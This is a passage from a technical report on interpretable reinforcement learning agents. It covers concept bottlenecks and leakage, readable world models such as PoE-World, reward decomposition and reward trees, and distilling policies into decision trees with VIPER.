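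GRAIL relies on OCAtari to supply the objects and on a language model to write the rules and the first definitions. In the full games, the logical rules share control with an ordinary neural policy that works on pixels.

### What concept labels cost

Another way to tie a variable to its name is to train the network on labelled examples, such as thousands of images marked "door open" or "door closed". For a reinforcement learning agent this can take a great deal of labelling, because the usual method requires a label at every step of training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) greatly reduced the number of labels needed for agents that play from images.

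Their method alternates between two phases. In one, the agent plays and collects images, keeping each with only a small probability because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Several copies of the concept network then predict the concepts in each image, and the method requests labels for the images on which they disagree most. In the other phase, the concept network stays fixed and the agent learns to act on its outputs. Alternating matters because the agent reaches new situations as it improves. In a version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it earned 23% of the best possible reward when only the first 500 images were labelled, and 100% when the same number of labels was spread over four rounds.

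| Environment | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, usual method | Share of best reward | Concept error | GPT-4o's labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from pixels | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 5% | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 0% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 5% | 82% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 24% | 87% |

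The CartPole errors are mean squared errors, and the others are shares of wrong predictions. If a person needed ten seconds per image, 10 million labels for Pong would take more than three years of continuous work, and 5,000 would take 14 hours. But Ye and colleagues simulated a perfect human annotator by taking the correct labels from the environments' source code or the console's memory. The agents themselves saw only images, so they had to learn to recognize concepts from pixels, unlike an agent that reads its objects through OCAtari.

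The last column shows the results with labels from GPT-4o instead. The agents reached 83% and 88% of the best reward in DoorKey and DynamicObstacles, two small grid worlds, but less than a quarter of it in the other three environments. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models are far stronger, so these results are weak evidence of what automatic labelling could achieve today.

The Pong result is the most puzzling, because the agent played perfectly while 24% of its concept predictions were wrong. This may be partly because the test was strict. Pong's concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values each, and a prediction that missed by one counted as an error. But the policy learned to act on the predicted concepts, not the true ones, so it could also have learned to use consistent errors. For example, if the concept network always misplaces the ball in the same way just before a bounce,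 the policy could use that error to predict the bounce. A person who read "ball at 40" would then miss information that the policy was using.

### The concept bottleneck

LICORICE is an example of a concept bottleneck, an architecture that researchers first developed for classifying images. A concept encoder $g$ maps the input $x$ to predicted concepts $\hat{c}$, and a second function $f$, often called the head, maps the concepts to the output:

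$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

An agent takes an observation as input and outputs an action or a probability for each action, so the policy is $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$. All information about the input is meant to pass through the named concepts $g(s)$. If $f$ is simple, people should be able to explain each output in terms of these concepts. They can also intervene by replacing a wrong concept with the correct value and observing how the output changes. In DoorKey, changing only the concept "door open" was enough to change the agent's action.

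The usual way to train both parts together is to minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

$$\lambda\, L_c(\hat{c}, c) + L_y(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $c$ stands for the true concepts and $y$ for the correct output. A large $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the concepts. In a soft bottleneck, each predicted concept is a probability such as 0.83. In a logit bottleneck it is an unlimited score. A hard bottleneck rounds each concept to 0 or 1, and in the strictest version the engineer trains the encoder only on concept labels and the head only on true concepts, so the two never influence each other.

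The concept loss rewards a variable for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. This gap is central to the argument of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025). A number between 0 and 1 has many decimal places, and the network can use the ones that don't affect the concept prediction to send other information to the head, which researchers call concept leakage. In the worst case, one variable could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

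### Leakage in an example with two concepts

Mutual information makes the idea precise. The entropy $H(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $y$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(a; y)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a concept leaks information about the task if the learned variable is more informative about the output than the true concept is. Their score for concept $i$ is

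$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

They illustrate leakage with two binary concepts and the task $y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is 1 half of the time. The output is then 1 in three cases out of four, so $H(y)$ is 0.811 bits. The output is certain when $c_1$ is 1, but when $c_1$ is 0 it equals $c_2$, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing $c_1$ therefore leaves 0.5 bits on average, so $I(c_1; y)$ is 0.311 bits.

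Now suppose that a soft bottleneck learns these values for the first concept:

| True $c_1$ | True $c_2$ | Output $y$ | Learned $\hat{c}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Rounding $\hat{c}_1$ always gives the correct value of $c_1$, so its accuracy as a predictor of $c_1$ is 100%. But the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 reveals $c_2$, and with it the output. The learned variable removes all 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the output, and its leakage score is $(0.811 - 0.311)/0.811 \approx 0.62$. A person would read 0.3 as "probably not concept 1", but the head could use it as a signal that concept 2 is present.

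The same variable also contains half a bit about the second concept, although the true concepts are unrelated. Parisini and colleagues score this leakage between concepts separately. When they trained real networks on the OR task, a hard bottleneck learned values close to the true ones, but a soft bottleneck with $\lambda = 1$ already showed extra structure. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the values for the first concept resembled the output more than the concept.

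Two other definitions would miss the leak in the table. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, the information that the learned variables add about the output once all the true concepts are known. In the OR example this is zero, because the true concepts already determine the output. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as any accuracy above that of the best possible predictor with access to the true concepts, which is also zero here. These two definitions detect only information from outside the concept list. The score of Parisini and colleagues also detects information that is on the list but in the wrong variable, which misleads a person who reads the variables one at a time.

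### How much leakage researchers have measured

High accuracy does not rule out leakage. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two soft bottlenecks that both predicted the concepts and the task with 100% accuracy. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first network did as well as a head trained on true concepts from the start, but the second, trained with a smaller $\lambda$, scored 67 percentage points lower than such a head. The second network had learned to depend on details in its predicted concepts that the true values don't contain, so correcting the concepts lowered its task accuracy.

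Giving more weight to the concept loss reduced leakage in soft bottlenecks but didn't remove it, and logit bottlenecks leaked more even at their best. Two other causes of leakage lie in the design. One is a head that is too simple for the task, such as a linear formula for a non-linear rule, which tends to push the missing complexity back into the concepts. This makes interpretability harder because a simple head is the part people find easiest to read. The other is an incomplete concept list. Parisini and colleagues describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, training rewards the network for encoding clues about that in a concept such as tumour grade.

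Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the learned variables reveal about task-relevant features missing from the concept list, beyond what the true concepts reveal. They also built a stricter model with an extra loss term, which predicts each learned variable from its true concept alone and penalises whatever that prediction misses. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of their model.

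| Image dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to recognise an object's shape, but the concepts describe other properties. A bottleneck that passes on only its named concepts should therefore do badly, and the strict one does. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy must come almost entirely from leakage, meaning information that its concepts don't name. It even kept some information that was useless for the task. In Shapes3D, this information removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the strict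 model removed hardly any of the leakage, so the method doesn't yet solve the problem for more varied images.

Hard bottlenecks are safer because a binary concept can carry at most one bit. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in theirs, where the encoder and the head never influence each other. However, Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts leaked, although less than soft ones. Both findings can be true, because enough binary variables can together form a code. Twenty-two concepts allow more than four million combinations, and a head that learns from predicted concepts can exploit combinations that make no sense as descriptions. Kalampalikis and colleagues try to limit this by fixing in advance which concepts may affect which outputs. In their clothing example, the prediction "T-shirt" depends directly on a single concept, "tops".

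All these measurements come from classification, mostly of images but also of synthetic and tabular data, and none come from reinforcement learning. LICORICE should reduce leakage because reward cannot change the concept network while the policy is learning, and because the policy receives only the most probable value of each concept that has a fixed set of values. That doesn't rule out the regular mistakes in Pong. The scores would also need adjusting for an agent, because they compare the concepts with a correct output, and the correct action is usually unknown. An engineer could instead use the agent's own action $a$ and estimate $I(a; \hat{c} \mid c)$, which measures how much the action depends on anything besides the true concepts. This test looks feasible for Atari games, where the true concepts are available from memory.

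### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model without leakage therefore has to be inaccurate. When the concepts are incomplete, $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is greater than zero, meaning that the input contains information about the output that the concepts lack. A useful model has to get this information to the head.

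Espinosa Zarlenga proposes the term "benign leakage" for cases where the learned variables preserve the missing information and the part that represents each concept is separable from the rest, so that people can change the concept without disturbing anything else. To encourage this, training adds a loss for mistakes the model makes when given the true values of all the concepts.

The main experiment used photographs of birds and only 22 concepts. One model, which had 500 unnamed variables in addition to the concepts, identified 73% of the birds correctly. A model designed to prevent leakage identified 48%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model also improved when people corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five variables with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as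 in two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This evidence suggests that a model with leakage can still respond to correction, though unresponsiveness is one of the most common complaints about leakage. The paper also points out that critics seldom define the interpretability that leakage is supposed to destroy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may lead a model to rely on accidental features of its data, but regards this as a general weakness of neural networks.

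The defence is less convincing for full interpretability as this report defines it, because people can't name the 500 extra variables. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts, but hundreds of small contributions can still decide a close case, and the gain of 25 percentage points shows that the unnamed variables often do. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a non-leaky model with the same 22 concepts explains no more and makes many more mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model for identifying birds, but it means accepting that the model is only partly transparent.

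The argument's strength depends on whether an agent's designers can list everything that matters to the task. In Pong they can, because the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles are enough to play well, so leakage wouldn't help the agent. When designers can't make a complete list, they have to choose between an agent that ignores relevant information and one that uses information they haven't named.

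## The agent's model of the world and its reward

An agent's inputs describe only the present, even when they are perfectly named. The agent uses its transition model to predict what will happen next and its reward function to score those predictions.

A planning agent uses its transition model and reward function to compare possible sequences of actions. It feeds each sequence into the transition model one action at a time, predicting each state from the one before, and adds up the predicted rewards. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, observes the result, and plans again. If people could read both components, they could redo this calculation and find the predicted event that led the agent to reject an action.

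### Predictions that people can watch but not read

Most transition models for images compress each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict the next latent state. The Dreamer agents work this way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. One network compresses the video frames, and a second predicts the compressed frames that follow an action. The second network also estimates rewards and values. In the last phase of training, the policy is trained on sequences that the model generates, using the model's reward estimates.

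A decoder can turn Dreamer 4's latent states back into pictures, so people can watch these practice sequences. But the pictures don't show what the model's predictions depend on. If the model predicts that a block of stone will break, that prediction might depend on the tool, the number of hits or something irrelevant in the background. To find out, someone would have to vary each of these and run the model again. The pictures may also leave out details of the latent state, which the policy uses to choose actions.

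Some agents plan without producing images that a person could inspect. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), MuZero, a well-known planning agent, learns latent states only to predict rewards and values, not to reconstruct the observation. *LePlanner* (2026) plans with latent states of 192 numbers and afterwards trains two decoders to turn the planner's predictions into images. The planner does not use the decoders, and one was better than the other, so a strange image may come from a decoder error rather than from the prediction.

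### Good players with poor models

A transition model can also be wrong without harming the agent much. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests the frozen world models of five rebuilt agents separately from the agents. When an independently trained policy played inside these models, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and a paddle disappeared or did not respond to the controls. The same models had produced consistent images when the agents' own policies played in them, so someone watching only those images would have missed the faults.

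Lu and colleagues then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score of a new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

These results come from one training run per agent, but Lu and colleagues also tested four of the agents on 26 Atari games and found the same gap in at least 22. They suggest that the model mainly gives the agent extra practice close to what it is already doing, while constant retraining on real games corrects the model's errors. Freezing the models partway through training made only some of the agents worse, so this explains at most part of the gap. One weakness was that the models drew the tiny ball poorly. Adding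 a penalty for drawing it wrongly improved the policies trained on images from four of the five models, but none reached a positive average score.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found a similar mismatch in simple physical tasks such as balancing a pole. They call a latent model faithful if its predicted next latent state matches the encoding of the real next observation, $\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$, and if different physical states never share a latent state. None of the agents they tested solved its task with a faithful model. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another agent that plans in a latent space, could earn high rewards even when their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. Models that worked from pixels had particular trouble with velocity.

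Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed TD-MPC2's networks for estimating reward, estimating value and proposing actions, and planned with the transition model alone. The pixel-based agents' rewards dropped sharply in two of the three tasks, which means that the other networks had been compensating for the model's errors. A readable version of such a transition model would explain little about the agent, because a model can explain an agent's decisions only if it is accurate and the decisions depend on it.

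### How small errors compound

Planning makes accuracy harder to achieve, because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error. Suppose that a model adds a new error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ pixels to an object's position at every step, and that the dynamics multiply any existing error by $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is

$$e_H = \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

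| Dynamics | Error after 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fade ($L = 0.9$), as with a damped spring | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Errors persist ($L = 1$), as with a ball in free flight | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Errors grow ($L = 1.1$), as with a falling pole | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 116.4 |

The same model of the world can be excellent for one task and useless for another. Collisions can magnify small prediction errors. If the model places a ball one pixel too high, the ball may miss the paddle in the prediction but hit it in the game, and everything predicted afterwards is wrong. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 20-step plan right only 36% of the time.

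Errors compound in the same way in readable models, but a person can trace a bad prediction to the rule that caused it and correct the rule.

### Objects, graphs and programs

Object-based models predict how each object will move instead of how the whole latent state will change. Glanois and colleagues describe a model that divides each frame into blobs of pixels, tracks them, groups blobs that move alike into objects, and predicts the objects' motion with decision trees. Relational models state rules for types of objects, so a rule that works for one ball also works for three. When a neural network predicts each object's motion, people can read the list of objects but not how the model predicts their motion, and Glanois and colleagues rate such models as only partly decomposable.

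A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. In Pong, arrows would run from the ball's height and vertical speed to its next height, and from the paddle's position to the ball's next direction. A person could also check that no arrow connects the score display to the ball. The graph doesn't show how large an effect is, so each variable also needs a formula or a table. Schema networks, which Glanois and colleagues include among the decomposable models, learn such a graph over objects and their attributes and use it to predict transitions and rewards.

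A program can contain the whole rule for how the world changes, and people can run, test and edit it. WorldCoder, an early example, has a large language model write and repair a single Python program that predicts the next state. WorldCoder assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it struggled beyond simple grid worlds.

### How PoE-World proposes, tests and keeps a rule

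*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones. The system starts with a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, which shows how the game works but doesn't have to show the player succeeding. It gives short stretches of the demonstration to a language model, which proposes rules as Python code, such as "if the player is on a platform and the action is LEFT, the player's horizontal velocity is −2".

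The system turns each rule into a probability distribution, with a peak at the value the rule predicts and a little probability everywhere else. A rule has no effect on anything it doesn't mention. The transition model is the weighted product of all the rules:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}.$$

Next, the system chooses the weights $\theta_i$ that make the recorded transitions most probable, then deletes every rule whose weight falls below a threshold. After the agent has played more, the system proposes new rules and refits the weights.

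Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. One rule gives −2 a probability of 0.9 and the other values 0.05 each, while a mistaken rule gives 0 a probability of 0.9 and the other values 0.05 each. If both rules have a weight of 1, the product gives −2 and 0 the same probability, about 49% each. If the recording shows the player moving left repeatedly, the mistaken rule's weight falls. When it reaches 0.1, the model gives −2 a probability of 89%. If the weight falls much further, the system deletes the rule.

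Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the rules by planning with them in Pong and in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game in which most agents never reach the first reward.

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO (a standard model-free method), 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
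| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less play than PPO but still lost badly at Pong. In a separate test, its planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge. On random frames from that game, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is more accurate than WorldCoder's but much longer, with over 4,000 lines of code compared with fewer than 100. WorldCoder's model let the player fly around the map, and some WorldCoder programs included bullets that don't exist in the game. A person can check any one of PoE-World's rules in a minute, but understanding the whole model is much harder because a prediction may depend on many rules and their weights.

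PoE-World also needs a list of objects as input and doesn't learn from pixels. It gets the list from OCAtari, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust by hand for each game. *One Life to Learn* (2025) rewrote PoE-World's rule generator for a different game because the original works only for Atari.

### Newer program-based models

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returned to a single program per game. Its test holds an action for several frames and checks whether the program predicts the player's position to the exact pixel. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program was correct for 48.7% of the actions the planner chose, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World's rules, and the agent reached five of eight subgoals. PoE-World's own planner was too slow, so Dong and colleagues replaced it, which means they did not test the complete PoE-World agent. Mind-Studio still relies on OCAtari's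 objects and also needs a file that describes the game's layout and controls.

In other work, a coding agent writes the transition model while it plays. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tests this on 25 puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent writes a Python model of the game and checks that it reproduces every recorded observation exactly. A helper program then carries out a plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the model's prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 games.

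In Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a version of the agent with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels of the same games. At the highest effort setting, an agent that had to keep only a written description of each game also completed every level. Success therefore doesn't show that the program guided the agent's choices, and in both studies the agent could act without consulting it. A model that passes the replay check may also be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met. Finally, these games provide grids of 64 by 64 symbols, which are much easier to turn into a program's variables than camera images.

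Newer vision models may narrow that gap. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) describes a robot program that succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts when a segmentation model located the objects in camera images, and in 27 when the simulator supplied their true positions. *Programmable World Model* (2026) instead uses a neural network to draw the images, while a program keeps track of the game's state. Its rules are readable because people define them in advance, so the method doesn't solve the problem of learning them.

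### Agents without a transition model

The Q-values of a model-free agent such as DQN can't replace a transition model. Suppose the reward is −100 for a collision and −5 for a scratched bumper. Without discounting, an action with a Q-value of −5 might have a 5% chance of causing a collision, or it might be certain to scratch the bumper.

Under the lenient definition of full interpretability, such an agent does not need a transition model. That is reasonable for MountainCar, because its equations of motion are published, but there are no such equations for pedestrians. A model-free car that brakes for pedestrians in good time has learned something about how they move and stores that knowledge in its weights. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite a formal argument by Richens and colleagues that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must learn a world model implicitly, and other researchers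 have found planning inside trained model-free networks. For tasks like driving, then, leaving out the transition model evades the interpretability requirement, because the network still makes predictions but people have no explicit model in which to inspect them.

### Splitting a reward into parts

The reward is often the easiest component to read because a person wrote it. But a single total doesn't show the trade-offs behind a decision. Reward decomposition makes some of them visible. The designer splits the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each. Saulières classifies this as a way of explaining individual actions.

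For example, a car behind a cyclist might receive a reward for progress and a penalty of 100 for a collision. Overtaking now would earn 8 points for progress with a 5% risk of a collision, while waiting would earn 4 points with a 0.5% risk.

| Action | Progress | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Wait | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

The car waits because it gains 4.5 points of safety and loses only 4 points of progress. The totals alone would give an engineer only the half-point difference. With the separate parts, the engineer can see this trade-off and also that the decision would change if the collision penalty were below about 89.

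The parts add up only if they describe the same future. Each Q-function therefore has to assume that the next action is the one with the best total:

$$Q_k(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s', a^*)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a').$$

If each score were calculated using the next action that maximised it, the progress score might be based on overtaking and the safety score on staying behind. Even with correct training, the decomposition shows only that safety determined the choice. It doesn't show why the agent estimates the risk at 5%, and there is no further explanation if a neural network produces that estimate.

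### Reward machines

Many tasks reward a sequence of events, which a formula for a single step can't express. A reward machine handles this with a small diagram of stages, or in technical terms a finite-state machine. Each event can move the machine to a new stage and pay a reward. For a task in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the machine might look like this:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
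|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent picks up the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent opens the door | Door open | 0 |
| Door open | Agent reaches the goal | Finished | 1 |

Events that aren't in the table leave the stage unchanged and give no reward. The agent receives the current stage along with its observation, so it doesn't have to remember what it has already done. A reader can also find gaps in the table. For instance, the machine stays in "Has key" if the agent drops the key.

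Designers can write these machines by hand or derive them from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "first the key, then the door". Researchers have also learned them from data. Every machine also needs a detector for its events. If a neural network decides from pixels whether the door is open, the reward still depends on an uninterpretable network, even though the table is readable.

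Glanois and colleagues found less research on readable rewards than on readable transition models, although they consider rewards at least as important for understanding an agent's actions. In some more recent work, such as the agent NEXUS, language models write the reward function as code.

### Reward trees from human preferences

Experts can often recognise good flying without being able to write down a formula for it. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, learned a reward from comparisons instead. An evaluator sees two simulated flights and picks the better one. The method assumes that flight $j$ beats flight $i$ with probability

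$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,G_i - G_j}},$$

where $G$ is a flight's total reward. A flight with a total 2 points higher should win 88% of the time.

The method first finds the total reward for each flight that best fits the comparisons, and then grows a decision tree over 30 named features such as altitude and distance. Each leaf covers a type of situation. Its reward is the average reward per step of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time each spent there. For example, if a flight averaging 0.5 points per step spends four steps in a leaf and a flight averaging −0.5 spends one, the leaf's reward is 0.3. The method adds the splits that most reduce the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then prunes splits that contribute too little.

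Bewley and colleagues used simulated evaluators, so they knew the true reward and could measure how much worse agents flew with a reward tree. On a scale where 0 means flying as well as an agent with the true reward and 1 means flying at random, agents with reward trees scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.05 on three tasks. Agents with neural reward models scored 0.00, −0.03 and 0.01.

In return for this modest loss, people could find mistakes by reading the tree. When the task was to chase another jet, the true reward favoured a distance of 20 and heavily penalised altitudes below 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and included the altitude limit, but its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf rewarded being far from the target because of a single moment in an otherwise excellent flight. Bewley and colleagues traced this error to that flight, which would be very hard with a neural reward model. They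 have not yet tested the method with real pilots, whose judgements may be less consistent.

### What a readable reward leaves open

A readable reward shows what training encouraged, which may differ from what the agent learned to do. Suppose a driving agent loses points for passing a stop sign without stopping. If every stop sign in training stands at a junction, an agent that stops at signs and an agent that stops at junctions earn the same reward, but they behave differently when a sign stands somewhere else. The reward function is the same for both agents, so an engineer can read it to check whether the objective is badly written, but has to examine the policy to find out which behavior the agent learned.

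Bewley and colleagues' results also show that an agent's behaviour can be worse than its reward model would suggest. On two tasks, the reward trees predicted the evaluator's choices better than the neural models did, yet the agents that used the trees flew slightly worse. In the chase task, the best tree gave a low reward for flying below the altitude limit, but the agent still went below it in 8 of 500 flights.

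Reward and behaviour are more closely linked in an agent that plans, because it uses the reward directly in every decision. Bewley and colleagues' agent searches for the sequence of ten actions that the tree scores highest, so a reader knows the search's objective. However, the tree scores states predicted by a transition model made of five neural networks, each with four hidden layers of 200 units. If the networks wrongly predict that a dive will end above the altitude limit, the agent may choose the dive even though the tree penalises flying below it.

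## Decisions: trees, programs and logical rules, and how they grow with the task

An agent that plans works out each action from its predictions, but most reinforcement learning agents follow a stored policy, so people must be able to read that policy. Nearly all methods for learning readable policies start from named inputs, such as positions and speeds, and rely on another component to supply them.

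### Kinds of readable policy

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold, while a linear policy, like the three-line one for MountainCar, compares weighted sums of all the inputs. An oblique tree combines the two by comparing a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold at each test in the tree.

Even in Pong, an oblique tree can be much smaller than an ordinary one. If the paddle should move up whenever the ball is above it, the oblique tree needs only one test, which checks whether the ball's height minus the paddle's height is greater than zero. An ordinary tree can't compare two inputs directly, so it has to approximate the boundary in steps. If it divides the ball's height into 25 equal bands and uses one threshold for the paddle's height in each, it needs 49 tests and still gives the wrong direction in 1% of positions.

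*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem on eight Atari games. None of the ordinary trees performed nearly as well as the networks they imitated, but oblique trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six games. The oblique tests use only differences between two inputs, such as the horizontal distance between two objects, so each test still has an everyday meaning.

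A program can combine if-else conditions with arithmetic and can look back at earlier observations. These classes overlap. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, print a program that achieves the maximum score in CartPole:

$$\text{push left if } -0.16 - 0.31x - 2.1v - 6.6\theta - 2.3\omega > 0, \text{ otherwise push right.}$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. This is also a linear policy and an oblique tree with a single test.

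First-order logic adds variables that stand for objects. A rule for a climbing game might be

$$\text{up} \leftarrow \text{ladder}(L),\ \text{on}(\text{player}, L),$$

which means "go up if there is a ladder $L$ and the player is on it". The same rule works for one ladder or ten. A tree over raw coordinates would need separate tests for each ladder.

### Copying a trained network with VIPER

A network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, but a tree changes in jumps because each node must test one variable or another, for example speed or distance. Most researchers therefore train a network first and then fit a tree to its choices, which is called distillation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used distillation method designed to produce policies that software can check.

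The simplest form of distillation records the network (the teacher) while it plays and fits a tree (the student) to the recordings. But the recordings contain only the states the teacher reaches. A good Pong player never lets the paddle drift to the wrong end of the court, so the student gets no examples of how to recover from there. After one small mistake, the student is in a state it wasn't trained on, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

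An earlier algorithm, DAgger, solves this by letting the student play and asking the teacher what it would have done in each state the student visited. The teacher's answers become new training examples, so the student learns how to get out of the situations its own mistakes create. VIPER adds a way of deciding which states matter most:

1. The teacher plays a number of games, and VIPER stores each state with the teacher's action.
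2. VIPER gives each stored state $s$ the weight $w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$, using the teacher's value estimates. This is the loss from choosing the worst action there.
3. It draws a training sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it. The fitting algorithm, CART, adds one test at a time and always picks the one that best separates the actions.
4. The new tree plays. VIPER labels the states it visits with the teacher's actions, adds them to the stored data, and returns to step 2.
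5. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER compares all the trees and keeps the best.

Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the teacher's Q-values for the three movements are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. The weight is the difference between the best and worst values, which is only 0.01 here because the choice hardly matters. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the best and worst values are 0.90 and −0.80, the weight is 1.70, so VIPER samples this state 170 times as often as the first.

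Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem to show why counting a student's disagreements with its teacher isn't enough. One student differs from the teacher in a single state, but there it misses the only turning to the largest reward and earns nothing. Another differs almost everywhere, yet earns nearly as much as the teacher. The first student scores higher on fidelity, but a loss based on Q-values correctly ranks the second as better. Bastani and colleagues also proved a tighter limit than DAgger's on how far a student's performance can fall below the teacher's, provided the student's training loss is convex. Trees don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover VIPER.

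In Pong, the teacher was a DQN that took the screen as input, while the student took a short list of quantities, such as the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The 769-node tree that gains the last point has six times as many nodes as the tree that scores 20. If it were balanced, one decision would take only about nine tests, but reading the whole tree would still mean checking 385 leaves.

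VIPER produced a smaller tree, with 31 nodes, for a simplified Pong with a wall instead of an opponent. The tree played perfectly in 50 games, but a solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle oscillated and might miss. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one test at the top to choose a safer action, a repair that would be much harder in a network. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

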